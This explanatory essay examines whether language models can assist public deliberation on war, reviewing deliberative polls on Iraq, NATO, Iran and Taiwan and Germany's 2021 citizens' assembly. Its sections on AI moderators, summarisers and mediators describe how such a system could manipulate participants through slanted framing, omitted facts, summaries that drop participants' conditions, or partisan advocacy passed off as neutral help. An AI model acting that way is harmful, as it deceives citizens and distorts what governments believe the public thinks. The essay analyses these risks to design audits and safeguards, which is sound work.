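# Using AI to Support Democratic Deliberation About War Without Manipulating It

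## How publics deliberate about war and what an AI could do

Public deliberation brings ordinary citizens together to learn about a political question, debate it and give a considered view. Governments, universities and charities have organised such meetings since the 1970s, mostly on town planning, health and the environment, and occasionally on war and defence. Organisers usually choose participants by lot so that they resemble the wider population. In the past few years, some organisers have begun to use language models, the text-generating AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for parts of the work. A model can run a discussion, answer questions or summarise what a thousand people said. It can also bias any of these tasks, and on a question of war the sponsor (the body that commissions the meeting and sets its question) may badly want a particular answer.

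### Two formats

A deliberative poll surveys people before and after a weekend of study and discussion. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, devised it in 1988. Pollsters first question a random sample of the population, then send the members briefing materials with the arguments for and against each proposal and invite them to one place. Fishkin and Luskin describe participants answering a second questionnaire when they arrive. Over the weekend, participants talk in small groups under trained moderators, and each group prepares questions for competing experts and politicians to answer in a full session. At the end, everyone answers the original questions again.

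A deliberative poll produces a table of participants' opinions before and after they deliberate. A careful organiser also puts the same questions to a control group, a comparable sample that does not deliberate, because the news can change opinions too. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* reports over 150 such polls in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions.

A citizens' assembly takes far longer and ends with written recommendations. Organisers may post 10,000 to 20,000 invitations and draw the members from those who accept, so that the group matches the population on traits such as age and sex. Members first hear from experts, campaigners and people affected by the issue, and can ask for more witnesses if they think something is missing. Facilitators then help them weigh the options. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, sets out a process in its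 *Deliberative Democracy Toolbox* in which members draft the recommendations in their own words and the public authority answers each one with reasons. The assembly votes on the final text, and members who are outvoted often add a minority report.

Citizens' assemblies are smaller than deliberative polls and meet for much longer. In *Models of representative deliberative processes*, Česnulaitytė compared 289 cases that public authorities had commissioned. The six citizens' assemblies among them averaged 90 people and 18.8 days of meetings, spread over 47 weeks. The deliberative polls averaged 226 people and 1.6 days.

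Deliberative polls and assemblies also differ in where an AI could do damage. Participants in a deliberative poll cannot change the questions, so whoever writes the questionnaire and the briefing has most of the influence, and software that summarises the discussion has little effect on the result. An assembly produces written recommendations, and wording from any software that summarises or drafts along the way can end up in them. The poll is also easier to check, because an organiser could give half the small groups an AI moderator and half a human one, then compare how opinions moved. An assembly of ninety people writes a single report, so there is no other report to compare it with.

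### Why war is a hard subject

The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020), which includes Česnulaitytė's chapter, recommends deliberation for dilemmas about values, problems with trade-offs and long-term issues. It advises against deliberation for urgent decisions, late-stage decisions with few options left, national security issues and yes-or-no questions. All four of these exclusions apply to a decision about whether to go to war next week.

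Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle to public deliberation about war. In 2002 and 2003 the American and British governments argued that Iraq held banned weapons, citing intelligence that citizens could not inspect. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles. Participants in an American deliberative poll on Iraq in early 2003 could not test the governments' claim. Balanced briefing materials do not solve this problem, because an editor can balance only the arguments and facts that are public.

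A crisis also leaves little time to deliberate. Preparation alone often takes ten weeks or more, according to the OECD, while the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasted thirteen days. A standing panel, recruited and briefed in advance, could start sooner, but its members would still have to learn the details of the crisis as it unfolded.

Another problem is that the government both defends a policy on war and supplies much of the information citizens use to judge it. When a city plans a road, residents know the street and can contradict the engineers. Chwalisz's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* finds that public deliberation is most often about subjects like this, where people can draw on their own experience. Few citizens have experience of an enemy's missile programme, so they learn about it mainly from the government. Having an independent organiser run the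 meeting helps with the choice of speakers but less with the facts, because the organiser gets many of them from the same government.

Crises also change what people think of their leaders. In *Presidential Popularity from Truman to Johnson*, John Mueller (1970) studied Gallup's approval ratings of American presidents and described a "rally round the flag" effect, in which approval tends to jump after a sudden, dramatic international event that directly involves the president, then falls back. Approval can rise even when the event is a failure, as John F. Kennedy's did after the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba in 1961. Gallup later measured a far bigger jump for George W. Bush, from 51 to 90 per cent within two weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. People who approve of a president don't necessarily want a war, but a sample that meets at such a moment may contain few people willing to argue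 with the government. Without a control group, nobody could tell whether opinions shifted because of the discussion or because the rally was fading.

Finally, a bombardment cannot be undone the way a town can reopen a closed road. Good practice in deliberation relies on later evaluation, which comes too late for people killed in a war. Many of those who bear the consequences live in another country, so a random sample of the deciding country's citizens will not include them.

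### Entering a war, ending one, and planning for defence

These difficulties affect some decisions more than others. All of them affect the decision to enter a war, especially secrecy and haste. The yes-or-no form of the question is less of an obstacle than the OECD's warning suggests. Česnulaitytė records that in 2017 the South Korean government asked 471 citizens to spend three days deciding whether work on two nuclear reactors should resume. They recommended that it should, and the government resumed it. But that decision was about civilian energy, and it could wait while the citizens deliberated.

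The public often has more time to deliberate about ending a war than about starting one, and by then it has seen some of the losses. But the government now has a negotiating position to keep secret. If it publishes a finding that 70 per cent of its citizens would give up a province for peace, the enemy learns what it could demand. Deliberating on general principles, or on a draft settlement that both sides have already seen, reduces this risk. Recruiting participants also becomes harder, because the people with most at stake may be at the front, under occupation or abroad as refugees.

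Long-term defence policy covers spending, conscription, alliances and whether to hold nuclear weapons. It involves values and trade-offs over decades, and the OECD thinks deliberation suits such questions. Much of the relevant evidence is also public. Opinions shifted during a 2011 deliberative poll in South Korea on unification with the North. Stanford University reports that the share of participants who thought South Korea should possess nuclear weapons fell from 53 to 34 per cent, while support for continuing humanitarian aid to the North regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43 to 78 per cent. The published table shows no control group, so it is uncertain whether deliberation caused these shifts.

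In the same table, agreement that unification is "unnecessary" rose from 72 to 91 per cent, even though agreement that it would benefit South Korea also rose, from 48 to 73 per cent. Participants may have held both views, or the label may be a mistake for "necessary". If it is a mistake, any person or machine that copied the row into a summary would report the opposite of what participants thought.

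### The jobs an AI could take

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) draws on 50 uses of AI in 22 countries and sorts the tools into nine types, from translation to the simulation of policy scenarios. The most widespread are tools that analyse citizens' comments, chatbots that assist participants, and translation tools. Five jobs for AI most directly affect what a group ends up thinking, or what others believe it thought.

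An *AI moderator* allots turns, prompts quiet members and moves a group through its agenda. (The OECD calls this facilitation and keeps "moderation" for filtering spam and abuse.) Trained facilitators are scarce, so software could let many more groups meet. But it could also steer a discussion by how it divides speaking time. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) objects to equal speaking slots because people differ in how much they can say in a minute, and because a personal story may need longer. In a discussion of war, equal slots could cut short a veteran's or refugee's story.

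Participants could ask a language model factual questions at any moment, such as what a treaty obliges the country to do or what a brigade costs, instead of waiting for an expert. But the model's choice of facts could skew the discussion. If someone asks about the cost of a deployment, it might give the budget figure and leave out the expected casualties. If it draws on official documents, it will tend to repeat the government's account. Experiments on other political subjects have found that conversations with language models can change people's opinions.

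AI can make briefing materials easier to read. Swindon's council in England built a tool that turns technical documents into a simplified format for people with learning disabilities, and defence papers could be simplified in the same way. But the author of a briefing also decides which options it presents. A paper that offers only "a limited strike" and "a full campaign" excludes diplomacy without arguing against it. Chwalisz and colleagues would therefore keep human specialists involved in framing the evidence and writing the first drafts, and use AI to turn the material into other forms, such as podcasts or video.

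An *AI summariser* condenses what many people said or wrote into a shorter account. In Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, a 40-person assembly deliberated in seven languages, and at the end of the day each member received a summary in their own language that a facilitator had reviewed. Such summaries are useful, but they can drop the reservations that made a majority possible. Shutaro Aoyama, who helped develop a reflection tool for Japanese assemblies, calls this failure "ventriloquism with good UX" (user experience), because the system produces a coherent view on someone's behalf and presents it to them as their own.

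An *AI mediator* goes further and drafts a joint statement, then revises it in response to the group's criticism. It might find wording that two hostile camps accept faster than they would on their own, but they might equally accept it only because it is vague. People who want sanctions and people who want air strikes could both sign a call for "a firm response to aggression", and a minister could then quote it in support of either policy.

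Chwalisz and colleagues argue that participants who leave the sorting and drafting to an AI get less practice at judging together, even when the output is good. Facilitators told them that the group loses energy when an AI takes over that work. These claims rest on practitioners' testimony and reasoning, with no controlled comparison, and the examples come from subjects other than war.

### Manipulation and the safeguards against it

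All five jobs involve influence, which is not objectionable in itself, since deliberation exists so that people can change one another's minds. Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) offers a way to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion. Beliefs, desires and emotions can be more or less fitting. A belief should follow the evidence, for example, and fear should be in proportion to the danger. On Noggle's account, a manipulator tries to move someone away from what the manipulator takes to be the fitting state, while an honest persuader tries to move them closer to it. A speaker who warns of enemy missiles is persuading if they think the threat is grave, but manipulating if they think it is slight and give the warning to frighten people into agreement.

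This account depends on intention, so it is hard to apply to software. An AI summariser can mislead a whole assembly without anyone intending it. *Online Manipulation*, by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019), instead defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. For an AI in a public process, it is best to define manipulation by how the influence works. Influence is manipulative if it works by deceiving people, hiding itself or bypassing their judgment, instead of offering reasons they can examine. A general who argues for conscription under their own name and takes questions is persuading people openly, and so is a chatbot clearly labelled as one side's advocate. The same chatbot becomes a tool of manipulation if it gives the same arguments while labelled as a neutral assistant.

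None of this requires a false sentence. Suppose a government asks 100 citizens about sending 2,000 soldiers to an ally under attack.

- **The question.** "Should we keep our promise to defend our ally?" and "Should we send 2,000 soldiers into a war?" describe the same proposal and invite different answers.
- **The evidence.** The briefing reports, correctly, that the ally has asked for help and that the army has the troops. It leaves out the enemy's threat to strike the sender's ports.
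- **The summary.** Sixty participants favour sending the soldiers, but 45 of those insist on a vote in parliament and a six-month limit. "Sixty per cent supported the deployment" is true. So is "only 15 per cent supported the deployment without conditions."

Every line would pass a fact-check, but the result is not neutral. *Neutrality* means not favouring one side in the choice of facts, arguments, wording or speaking time. Perfect neutrality may be out of reach, since every question has some wording and every list some order. A workable aim is to make choices that people on both sides can see and would accept as fair.

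Finding such a failure takes an *audit*, in which someone independent of an AI system's sponsor and maker checks its inputs, behaviour and outputs. The inputs matter because the finished summary looks sound, and only comparing it with the transcripts would reveal the 45 conditions. Chwalisz recommends clearly separating those who initiate a deliberation, those who run it and those who supervise it. That advice predates these tools, but it would rule out letting a defence ministry supply the model, write its instructions and check its work.

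*Contestability* is the ability of those affected to challenge what an AI did and have it corrected. One of the 45 should be able to object that the summary misstates their position, and get it changed before a minister reads it. The OECD's *Good Practice Principles for Deliberative Processes for Public Decision Making* already give participants the final say over the wording of their recommendations, and call for briefing documents and evidence to be published. Extending both rules to an AI's instructions and drafts would be a modest step for a town-planning panel but harder in defence, where some source material may be secret and there may be no time to make corrections before the decision.

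## American deliberative polls on Iraq, Iran and Taiwan

American researchers have run deliberative polls on the invasion of Iraq before it began, on the defence of NATO allies and the nuclear agreement with Iran, and on a possible Chinese attack on Taiwan. Opinion shifted in all of them, sometimes by a lot. Anyone who wants to use AI for part of this process needs to know how far opinion moves without it, because otherwise they may attribute every large shift to the AI.

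### Iraq, January 2003

From 10 to 12 January 2003, ten weeks before the United States invaded Iraq, 343 American adults met in Philadelphia to discuss their country's role in the world. *Informed Public Opinion About Foreign Policy* (Brady, Fishkin and Luskin, 2003) describes them as a random sample that matched the adult population in age, education, race, region, religion and military service. In a newspaper poll dated 12 January, two-thirds of Americans favoured military action to disarm Iraq, and almost as many believed that Iraq and al-Qaeda were planning new attacks together. Only one in six knew that none of the 11 September hijackers was Iraqi.

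The Kettering Foundation, a research institute concerned with democracy, prepared the briefing materials. According to PBS's *A National Issues Convention in Philadelphia*, the materials set out four perspectives on what America's global priorities should be. *Considered Opinions on U.S. Foreign Policy* (Luskin, Fishkin and Iyengar, 2004) lists the subjects as military intervention, democracy abroad, trade, poverty and AIDS, and the environment. Iraq was only part of the written agenda, but the researchers had the impression that participants talked mostly about the war.

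The experts ranged from Peter Brookes of the conservative Heritage Foundation to Kevin Martin of the campaign group Peace Action. The others included Lawrence Korb, an assistant defence secretary under Ronald Reagan, and Anne-Marie Slaughter of Princeton University. The Bush administration sent Richard Haass, the State Department's head of policy planning, to the last session, and the organisers chose Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, to appear opposite him.

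Brady and colleagues mix two kinds of comparison. For the questions about Iraq, they compare the participants with a control group. For the general questions about acting alone or with the United Nations, they compare the participants' first and final answers.

| Opinion | Participants afterwards | Comparison figure | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq is a threat | 87% | 74% | Control group |
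| The US should shift its focus from Iraq to terrorism | 46% | 57% | Control group |
| Invade if evidence of weapons convinces both the US and the UN Security Council | 77% | 73% | Control group |
| Invade if the evidence convinces only the US | 37% | 46% | Control group |
| Invade with no new evidence, if the US still has reasons to believe in the weapons | 22% | 31% | Control group |
| Act alone to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction | 44% | 58% | Same people before |
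| Act alone to stop terrorism | 52% | 67% | Same people before |
| Work with the UN to stop the spread of such weapons | 92% | 85% | Same people before |

After the weekend, participants were more worried about Iraq than other Americans were, and less willing to invade it without the Security Council.

The nine-point gap between 37 and 46 per cent very probably exceeds sampling error. The control group was a separate national sample, which the University of Maryland's Program on International Policy Attitudes questioned at the end of the same weekend. Neither Brady and colleagues nor Luskin and colleagues give its size, but national surveys seldom question fewer than several hundred people, and about 175 would be enough to bring the 95 per cent margin of error below nine points. The margin for a gap between two groups is 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂), where p is the share in each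 group and n its size. With 37 per cent of 343 people in one group and 46 per cent of the control group, the margin is 6.7 points if the control group had 500 members and 6.0 points if it had 1,000.

That formula assumes participants were independent, but they had spent two days influencing one another in 24 small groups. A modest correlation of 0.05 between members of the same group would raise the margin to about 7.3 points with 1,000 controls, which is still less than the nine-point gap. The four-point gap on invading with the Security Council's agreement would not be significant with a control group of any size, because the 343 participants alone contribute a margin of about 4.5 points. There is therefore no good evidence that deliberation changed support for a UN-backed invasion.

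A bigger worry than sampling error is that the researchers questioned the control group only once, after the weekend, so the two groups may have differed from the start. On some measures they apparently did. Luskin and colleagues asked people to place the Democrats and Republicans on a liberal-to-conservative scale. Participants improved by 10 points between their first and last interviews but finished 18 points ahead of the control group. Unless other Americans' knowledge had declined in the meantime, participants started about eight points ahead. They also seem to have started out less isolationist. People who give up a weekend to discuss foreign policy are probably more interested in it than those who stay at home, so part of the nine-point gap may have existed before participants met in Philadelphia.

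The before-and-after figures have a different weakness. The American Prospect reported that the organisers added the control group because they had asked the first questions months earlier and the public mood on Iraq kept shifting. The fall from 58 to 44 per cent in support for acting alone therefore reflects months of news as well as deliberation. Still, the two comparisons have different faults and agree on the direction of the effect, which makes the result more believable than either would alone.

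### The parallel online poll

Luskin, Fishkin and Iyengar ran a second deliberative poll over the internet in the same weeks, this time questioning the control group before and after. Its 280 participants talked by voice in 15 groups, for an hour twice a week over four weeks. They used the same briefing materials as the Philadelphia sample but heard different experts. Trained people moderated the groups, a job that Stanford has since automated for some of its polls. Luskin and colleagues put the size of the control group at 219, while Stanford News Service's *First-ever online deliberative poll reveals informed opinions on worldwide issues* puts it at 303.

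Opinions moved in broadly the same direction online as in Philadelphia. For example, the share who gave priority to protecting weaker nations against aggression rose from 56 to 68 per cent. Across nine policy scales, the two polls never showed significant changes in opposite directions.

The online poll had the better control group, but it gives less support than the Philadelphia poll to the idea that deliberation makes people wary of acting alone, the point that matters most for Iraq. On a 0-to-1 scale of preference for acting with other countries over acting alone, the Philadelphia participants rose from 0.733 to 0.786. The online participants rose only from 0.735 to 0.748, which could be chance, although they finished 0.028 above their control group, a small but statistically significant difference.

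The researchers also tested whether learning explained the changes, with the equation

P₂ − P₁ = γ₀ + γ₁I₂ + γ₂(P₁ − G₁) + u

Here P₁ and P₂ are a participant's opinion before and after deliberation, I₂ is their score on a foreign-policy quiz at the end, G₁ is the average starting opinion of the others in their small group, and u covers everything else. The coefficients γ₁ and γ₂ measure how strongly knowledge and distance from the group predict a change of opinion. If learning drives opinion, the participants who know the most at the end should have moved furthest in the direction the whole sample moved. Online, knowledge had a significant effect in that direction on five of the six scales where opinion had shifted. In Philadelphia it did so on only one of seven, even though participants there improved by 12 points on the quiz, compared with 4 online.

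This seems to count against the view that the Philadelphia participants changed their minds because they had learned something, but the quiz was a poor test of what they learned about the war. Only two of its questions, on the military share of the federal budget and the American veto in the Security Council, concerned war or security, so a participant could have learned a great deal about Iraq without improving their score. Luskin and colleagues also suspect that the Philadelphia discussions, held on the eve of the decision to go to war, were more partisan and emotionally charged than the online ones.

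### The weapons that did not exist

Speakers could correct some false beliefs during the discussion. The American Prospect reported that when a participant asked about Iraq and al-Qaeda, Haass answered that there was no proven direct link between them. Because Haass represented the administration, his answer was hard to dismiss as anti-war propaganda.

The banned weapons were a harder case, because in January 2003 nobody in Philadelphia could have shown that the stockpiles did not exist. Brady and colleagues name panellists with very different politics, but none who doubted that Iraq had the weapons. Many opponents of the war also believed the weapons existed, and argued that inspections or deterrence could contain the danger.

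Organisers usually balance a panel by the speakers' conclusions, choosing some who support an invasion and some who oppose it. This protects participants from one-sided advocacy, but not from a mistake that both sides make. It may even make the mistake more convincing, because listeners reasonably treat agreement between opponents as evidence. This may partly explain why 87 per cent called Iraq a threat, although people could fear a government that had invaded two of its neighbours without believing it had the weapons.

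The questions about invasion held up better, because each one specified what the evidence would show. By March 2003 UN inspectors had found no stockpiles, the Security Council had not authorised a war, and the United States invaded anyway. The closest situation in the questionnaire was the one where inspectors find nothing new and the US still has its reasons. Only 22 per cent of participants supported an invasion in that case. Most participants had settled on a policy that did not depend on knowing whether the weapons existed, which they had no way to know.

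Organisers could use such conditional questions deliberately whenever a case for war rests on secret evidence. They could also ask one expert to argue that the agreed facts are wrong, whether or not that expert supports the policy. A language model relying on the public record of 2003 would have repeated the error to every small group.

### NATO and the Iran agreement, September 2019

Sixteen years later, Fishkin's centre at Stanford and Helena, a non-profit that funds and runs projects on global problems, brought 523 registered voters to Dallas. The Stanford Center for Deliberative Democracy's *America in One Room* also reports a control group of 844, which answered the same questions before and after the event. Foreign policy was one of five subjects, alongside immigration, health care, the economy and the environment.

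Support for reaffirming the commitment to defend any NATO ally under attack rose from 72 to 83 per cent, and support for returning to the Iran nuclear agreement rose from 51 to 67 per cent. In that 2015 agreement, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018. Republicans moved most on both questions, by 18 points on NATO and 21 on Iran, both times away from the position of their own party's president.

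All these figures compare the same participants' answers before and after deliberation. The Stanford centre reports that the control group "evidenced little change on the issues", so the news is unlikely to have caused the shifts. The shifts are also too large to be explained by sampling error. Even a cautious calculation, which treats the two rounds of answers as coming from different people, gives a margin of error of about 5 points for the change on NATO and 6 for the change on Iran.

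Participants became more favourable to agreements with other countries, including both a promise to fight (the NATO commitment) and a compromise with an adversary (the Iran agreement), rather than simply more hawkish or more dovish. Support for rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact, also rose over the same weekend, from 47 to 74 per cent. Participants' scores on seven knowledge questions rose from 46 to 60 per cent, against a gain of one point in the control group, but it is unclear how much they learned about defence because the topics that the Stanford centre lists for those questions include neither NATO nor Iran.

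### Taiwan, June 2025

The largest shift on a question of war came in a Pennsylvania poll. Between 5 and 8 June 2025, 175 of the state's registered voters met in Philadelphia, while 502 others served as a control group. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* reports that support for giving Taiwan "military support" if China invaded rose from 35 to 69 per cent. It rose from 42 to 72 per cent among Republicans and from 30 to 69 per cent among Democrats. Over the same weekend, support for raising defence spending by 5 per cent a year fell from 44 to 29 per cent.

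With 175 people, the margin of error on the 69 per cent is 1.96 × √(0.69 × 0.31/175), or about 7 points. If the sample was representative, between 62 and 76 per cent of Pennsylvania voters would have reached the same view after the same weekend. Even the cautious method gives a margin of about 10 points on the change, so the 34-point rise is far larger than chance would explain. The 15-point fall in support for defence spending also exceeds that margin.

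The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's summary gives no control-group figure for Taiwan, although *America in One Room* (2025) lists a separate table of such comparisons. The size of the shift makes up for some of the missing information. Allowing for sampling error in both groups, the effect of deliberation would still be detectable unless support in the control group had also risen by more than about 22 points. It is hard to see what could have caused such a rise in early June 2025, when China had not attacked Taiwan.

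It is less clear what participants had agreed to, because "military support" could mean shipping missiles to Taiwan or sending American crews to fight the Chinese navy. Respondents in other surveys have reacted strongly to such differences. Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans oppose going to war over Taiwan* (2025), which surveyed 1,000 adults that April, found that only 24 per cent supported "a war over Taiwan". The 69 per cent therefore cannot be read as support for such a war.

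The German Marshall Fund, a foreign-policy think-tank, cites a survey in which 37 per cent of Americans wanted to help protect Taiwan with military force and 22 per cent did not, leaving about four in ten with neither view. If Pennsylvanians resembled them, much of the shift could have come from people forming an opinion for the first time. The doubling therefore need not mean that a third of the participants had opposed defending Taiwan and changed their minds.

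Participants had one long weekend to cover 65 proposals, according to the organisers' press release, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization*. Stephen Medvic, a political scientist who has run similar meetings, told Wilkie (2025), in *After deliberation, Pennsylvanians want better rural healthcare, federal judicial reform*, that covering so many topics so quickly may have muted the effect, and that a narrower agenda would have shifted opinions more and deepened understanding. Even so, opinion on Taiwan moved a long way.

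The lab's summary has one sentence on the arguments participants read and heard about Taiwan. According to that sentence, they weighed support for democracy and deterrence against the risk of escalation and the economic impact of a conflict. These headings are sensible, with two on each side, but a briefing could mention "escalation" without saying that China has nuclear weapons. Readers would need the full text to judge whether the two sides got equal treatment.

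The choice of speaker raises a plainer question about balance. Participants spent the final session with Hillary Clinton, the former secretary of state and Democratic presidential candidate, whose appearance the organisers had kept secret until that morning. Clinton said the US should make clear to China that invading Taiwan would cross a red line, according to Cole (2025), in *Hillary Clinton says she's not sure if America will remain the world's top superpower*. She also compared letting China control Asia to arguments made in the 1930s. When a participant asked how an invasion would affect imports, Clinton replied by criticising the president's tariffs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Hillary Clinton discusses diplomacy and defense at America in One Room/Pennsylvania event* (2025).

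The Stanford lab's press release promised experts "from both sides of the aisle", but no press report on the session names anyone who argued the opposite case on Taiwan. Haass and Brzezinski shared the last session in 2003, whereas Clinton had this one alone, shortly before the final questionnaire.

However, there are reasons to doubt that Clinton caused the shift. Republicans moved by 30 points, and a Democratic candidate seems an unlikely person to persuade them. WHYY's *Hillary Clinton makes surprise visit to Philly, talks foreign policy* also quotes her telling participants that "you have to invest in defense", yet support for higher defence spending fell. This is a rough test of her influence, because she had not endorsed the particular increase on the questionnaire. A short survey just before the session would have settled the question.

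### Group discussion, briefing materials and hawkish bias

If the speaker did not change the participants' minds, they may have persuaded one another. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion tends to move groups further in the direction they already leaned. This is a long-standing worry about group discussion, and the effect would be alarming in a group that already leaned towards war.

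Luskin and colleagues tested Sunstein's claim on their 2003 groups in two ways. On the scale for acting with other countries, 23 of the 24 Philadelphia groups moved further from the midpoint, as Sunstein would predict, but the whole sample had also moved in that direction. Measured against the average participant, only 13 of the 24 groups became more extreme, about what chance would produce. Across all nine scales, the share was about 40 per cent.

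Deliberation can leave a group's errors of judgment in place even when it doesn't make the group more extreme. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Joshua Kertzer, Marcus Holmes and colleagues (2022) ran three large experiments on biases that push people towards conflict. People tend to think less of a peace proposal because the enemy made it, to assume that harm done by an adversary was intentional, and to gamble when facing a loss, for instance by escalating a failing war instead of accepting a limited defeat. Groups showed these biases about as strongly as individuals did. Whether a group had a leader or decided as equals made no significant difference, and diverse groups did no better than uniform ones.

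These results are compatible with the deliberative polls, because the experimental groups had no briefing materials, competing experts or trained moderators, and the polls did not measure bias. A person can turn against a unilateral invasion and still distrust every offer the enemy makes. But the experiments are evidence against the hope that talking is enough to make people more careful about war. If deliberative polls have that effect, the information and the experts are a more likely cause than the discussion itself.

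The 2003 data suggest the same. When Luskin and colleagues separated the effect of a participant's own starting opinion from that of their group's average, the group average had no significant effect on any of the nine scales in Philadelphia. The test is fairly weak because randomly formed groups of about 14 people have similar averages. Still, which group a participant was in apparently mattered less than what all the groups had in common, chiefly the briefing materials and the panels.

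Brady and colleagues accept that this is "a fundamental issue", and respond by consulting experts with different views and opening the materials and sessions to the press. They could also point to the online poll, where different people with different moderators heard different experts and moved in much the same direction. But both polls used identical briefing materials, so the agreement between them could reflect either good arguments or a slant in the briefing.

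Balance between the parties may not help much here, because specialists from both parties tend to favour alliances and trade agreements more than ordinary voters do. A Republican specialist and a Democratic one can check each other's partisanship and still agree that America should lead. Even a panel that includes outsiders may not be balanced in practice. The 2003 programme showed a full range of views, but Adam Gordon, reporting for The American Prospect, thought the panellists at both extremes came across as "conspiracy theorists and nuts". Participants may have found only the panellists in the middle credible.

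A briefing can also be wrong, as happened in the Pennsylvania poll. Walker (2025), in *How would ordinary voters resolve Pennsylvania's big election policy debates?*, checked the sections on elections and found that one argument was backwards. The briefing said that letting officials process postal ballots before election day could delay the results, but election officials expect it to speed them up. Fishkin apologised and attributed the errors to an editing process in which staff had used some AI tools, and the lab dropped that proposal from its data. An advisory committee had reviewed the text and missed the mistake. It does not seem to have troubled participants either, as 96 per cent of them rated the briefing materials as valuable. Walker did not examine the section on Taiwan, which may or may not contain similar errors.

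An experiment could settle much of the dispute. Organisers could ask two teams with different outlooks to each write an accurate briefing on the same proposal, then randomly assign one of the briefings to each small group. If both sets of groups changed their views by similar amounts, the wording of the briefing could not be the main cause. Organisers could also repeat the questionnaire when participants arrive, as Fishkin and Luskin have described, to separate the effect of reading from the effect of the weekend.

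### Reading a large shift in support for force

Deliberation moved American opinion on force in different directions. Support for acting alone fell in 2003, while support for defending allies and partners rose in 2019 and 2025. Support for paying for a larger military fell the same weekend that support for defending Taiwan doubled. Those two results may be consistent, since some participants thought the country already had enough to deter an attack, but participants rated each proposal separately and nobody made them reconcile the two. A government that quoted only the Taiwan figure would be hiding the fall in support for paying for a larger military.

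The most consistent change was towards acting with other countries. Fishkin and his colleagues designed the polls, and the briefings and speakers came largely from the American foreign-policy world. Informed citizens may tend to reach that view on their own, or participants may have picked it up from the briefings and speakers. Polls run by organisers with a different outlook, or in countries with a different foreign-policy tradition, would be better evidence of which explanation is right than another poll of the same kind.

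Until then, the size of a shift is weak evidence of its quality. Support for defending Taiwan could rise by 34 points because undecided people had learned what was at stake, or because a briefing had played down the risk of nuclear war. The results table would look the same either way, and participants might rate the event the same too. If an AI ran the discussion, a 34-point shift would not show that it had manipulated anyone, since this poll produced one as large. Nor would a small shift rule out manipulation, because an AI can also hold people to a view that better information would have changed.

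## Public consultations on defence in Germany and Ireland

In Germany in 2021 and Ireland in 2023, politicians themselves put defence questions to the public. No government had commissioned the American deliberative polls, so nobody in office had to decide what to do with the results. Among many other topics, the German and Irish consultations both covered whose permission a country should need before sending soldiers abroad. The German organisers chose citizens by lot, while the Irish government invited experts to speak at a public forum.

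### Germany's assembly on its role in the world

In June 2020 the Council of Elders, a cross-party committee that manages the business of the German parliament (the Bundestag), agreed to try out a national citizens' assembly and proposed "Germany's role in the world" as the subject. Mehr Demokratie, an association that campaigns for citizen participation, organised the assembly with a partner group and hired three specialist institutes to run it. The project cost about 1.85 million euros. Foundations and private donors paid for it, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Germany’s Role in the World* (2021).

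The organisers drew 84 towns and villages by lot and wrote to 4,378 residents. Only 341 (fewer than 8 per cent) said they were interested, and the organisers chose 169 of them to resemble the population. Staff who observed the project for the Bundestag (2021) found that the members matched the population well on sex and migration background but poorly on education. People with only the lowest school-leaving certificate made up 10 per cent of members but 29 per cent of the population.

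The published selection criteria did not include political views. If people who distrust the army had thrown the letter away more often than others, nobody would have noticed. *Citizen Deliberation in Germany* (Dean, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022), a study of the country's previous national assembly, concluded that organisers should also balance participants' attitudes.

Members met online for 50 hours in January and February 2021. After opening lectures, the organisers split them at random into five groups of about 30, one of which discussed peace and security. Its nine experts included a retired general and a peace campaigner who argued for a non-violent security policy. Five of the nine worked for the defence ministry or state-owned bodies active in peacekeeping and development, so the government had considerable influence on the evidence even though it did not run the event.

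Experts gave short talks and then left, so they could not answer questions that came up in the small groups. The Bundestag's observers saw discussions proceed from a false premise because a speaker had left out a basic fact, and some moderators knew too little to correct misunderstandings. A language model could have answered some of these questions during the discussions. But a model that answered questions in every group could also spread its own phrases widely. The observers noticed that members at the final session were still repeating a comparison from the first lecture, in which the historian Timothy Garton Ash had likened Germany to a midfielder.

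### What the German members recommended

The assembly passed all 32 recommendations. Six came from the peace and security group.

| Recommendation | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Use the military only to defend Germany, protect human rights or help allies | 138 | 8 |
| Maintain a modern army for defence and peacekeeping | 137 | 9 |
| Act earlier to prevent conflicts, and keep the peace with as little violence as possible | 124 | 23 |
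| Respect local culture on missions abroad | 139 | 9 |
| Plan and evaluate peacekeeping missions thoroughly | 135 | 10 |
| Give the public clearer information about military missions | 132 | 12 |

The explanatory notes to these headings specified that a mission abroad would need a mandate from an international alliance to which Germany belongs, such as the UN, NATO or the EU. They also called for Germany to meet NATO's target of spending 2 per cent of national income on defence, and to renounce weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention.

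Members voted once on each recommendation, so nobody knows how many supported the spending target itself. A minister could have announced that 94 per cent of citizens wanted to spend 2 per cent on defence, when they had approved a package headed by a call for a modern army. An AI summariser would make the same mistake if it treated every note as though members had voted on it separately.

The large majorities are also somewhat weaker evidence of agreement than they appear. Only about 30 members had studied peace and security. The rest heard that group's proposals at the second-to-last session, on 17 February, and voted on 20 February, which some complained was too soon. According to Mehr Demokratie, the groups generally put forward only proposals that looked likely to pass. The Bundestag's observers found the meetings calm and consensual, but members often expressed sharper and more divided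 views in the anonymous online forum and in private messages to the organisers.

Another group recommended a "partnership-based relationship" with Russia, and the assembly approved this by 117 votes to 25. A year later Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Members could hardly have predicted the invasion, and many German politicians had misjudged Russia too. But the vote shows that an assembly's advice on security can go out of date quickly, even when a large majority supports it.

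### The evaluation and parliament's response

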